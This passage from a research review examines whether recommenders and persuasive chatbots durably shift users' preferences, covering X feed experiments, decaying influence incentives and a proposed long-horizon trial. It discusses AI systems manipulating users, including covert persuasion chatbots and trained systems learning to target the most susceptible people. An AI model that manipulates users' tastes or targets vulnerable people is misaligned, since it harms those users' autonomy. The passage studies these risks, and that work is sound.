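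An earlier team had reduced the same gap on X by 2.1 degrees in ten days by moving hostile posts down the feed. If such effects added up over time, six months should have produced far more than 1.5 degrees. The comparison is rough, because the two teams changed different things and the extension in the longer experiment could not alter what people saw on their phones. But Stray and colleagues suspect their effects had already levelled off.

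All these designs may miss changes in what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. In an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people, both groups still see posts written for the usual algorithm, so comparing the groups cannot reveal this shared effect.

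### What the results imply for the models

Several of the formal examples make people much too easy to change. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist after one exposure, and the partisans in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation change their habits within a session of 30 recommendations. Readers of the simulated news site that Krueger's group built always become more interested in whatever they see. Real people, by contrast, grew less fond of the relationship-seeking chatbot as the sessions went on.

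A system can still have an incentive to influence people when the effects are small, though the influence may take longer to become worthwhile. If the effects fade, the incentive can disappear. Suppose that a recommender loses 20 clicks by changing a user's taste and then gains 0.1 extra clicks a day. If the change is permanent, the recommender recovers the lost clicks after 200 days. If only 40% of the change survives each month, the extra clicks add up to about 3 in total, so the recommender never recovers the 20 it lost. Carroll and colleagues proved that influence is worthwhile over a long enough horizon when the changes are permanent, but their theorem does not cover changes that wear off. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of AI persuasion keep fading after the first month or settle at a lasting level.

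The effects that lasted or grew were of other kinds. Attachment to the chatbot built up over weeks. On X and the video platform, what lasted was at least partly outside the person, in a list of followed accounts and in what the recommender had learned. A remedy that protects only a user's opinions could still let a system change the surroundings that sustain them. Designers using a path-specific objective would have to decide whether the list of followed accounts is also delicate.

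Snapshots can also mislead about change over time. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated recommenders using records of real purchases and music listening. When they compared simulated users at the end of the simulation, those who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied tastes. But when they followed users whose reliance stayed the same, variety fell over time with every recommender they tried. The users were simulated, and variety in what people consume is only a rough guide to what they want.

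Clicks are a poor guide to preferences. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study which found that X's algorithm favours posts at odds with users' stated values, possibly because people stop to argue with them. Methods that infer preferences from engagement, such as the 2022 method by Carroll and colleagues, could wrongly count an angry reply as enjoyment.

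A small average effect can hide severe effects on a few people. If the three groups in the trial by Velez and colleagues were equal in size, about 1,050 people used the covert chatbot. Their average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 21 people moved by 1.7 standard deviations, a very large change, and nobody else moved at all.

That matters because a system can learn in training to target the few people who are susceptible, as happened with the vulnerable 2% in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. The covert chatbot followed its instructions with everyone and was not trained with rewards for picking out susceptible people. Severe cases were also rare in the real conversations that *Who's in Charge?* examined, so an average would barely reflect them.

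### The missing measurement

None of these experiments tracked people's preferences for months while they used a system optimised for long-term engagement. Kirk's group set the chatbot's warmth by hand, and the assistants in the other two trials followed instructions to persuade. The sleep-reminder experiment ran for about two months on a working commercial recommender, but it measured how much people watched. The six-month feed experiment tested rankings that researchers had designed to do good.

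The measurement would require two recommenders that differ only in horizon, one rewarded for the next click and the other for engagement over several months. Every month, researchers would ask users of both to choose from the same menu of items outside the feed and to say what they would like to see more of. Without a common menu, a change in what the recommender offers could be mistaken for a change in what people want.

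Such a trial would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.034 standard deviations, though fewer could be enough if people's initial answers predicted their later ones well. Many participants would also drop out before the end. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last.

Large platforms have enough users and could run the trial most easily. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that independent researchers remain severely constrained in what they can test on those platforms. They point to open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build a recommender and run it on live feeds without the company's cooperation. Researchers could train a recommender there for long-term engagement, with users who had agreed to take part, and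 see whether those users' preferences changed.
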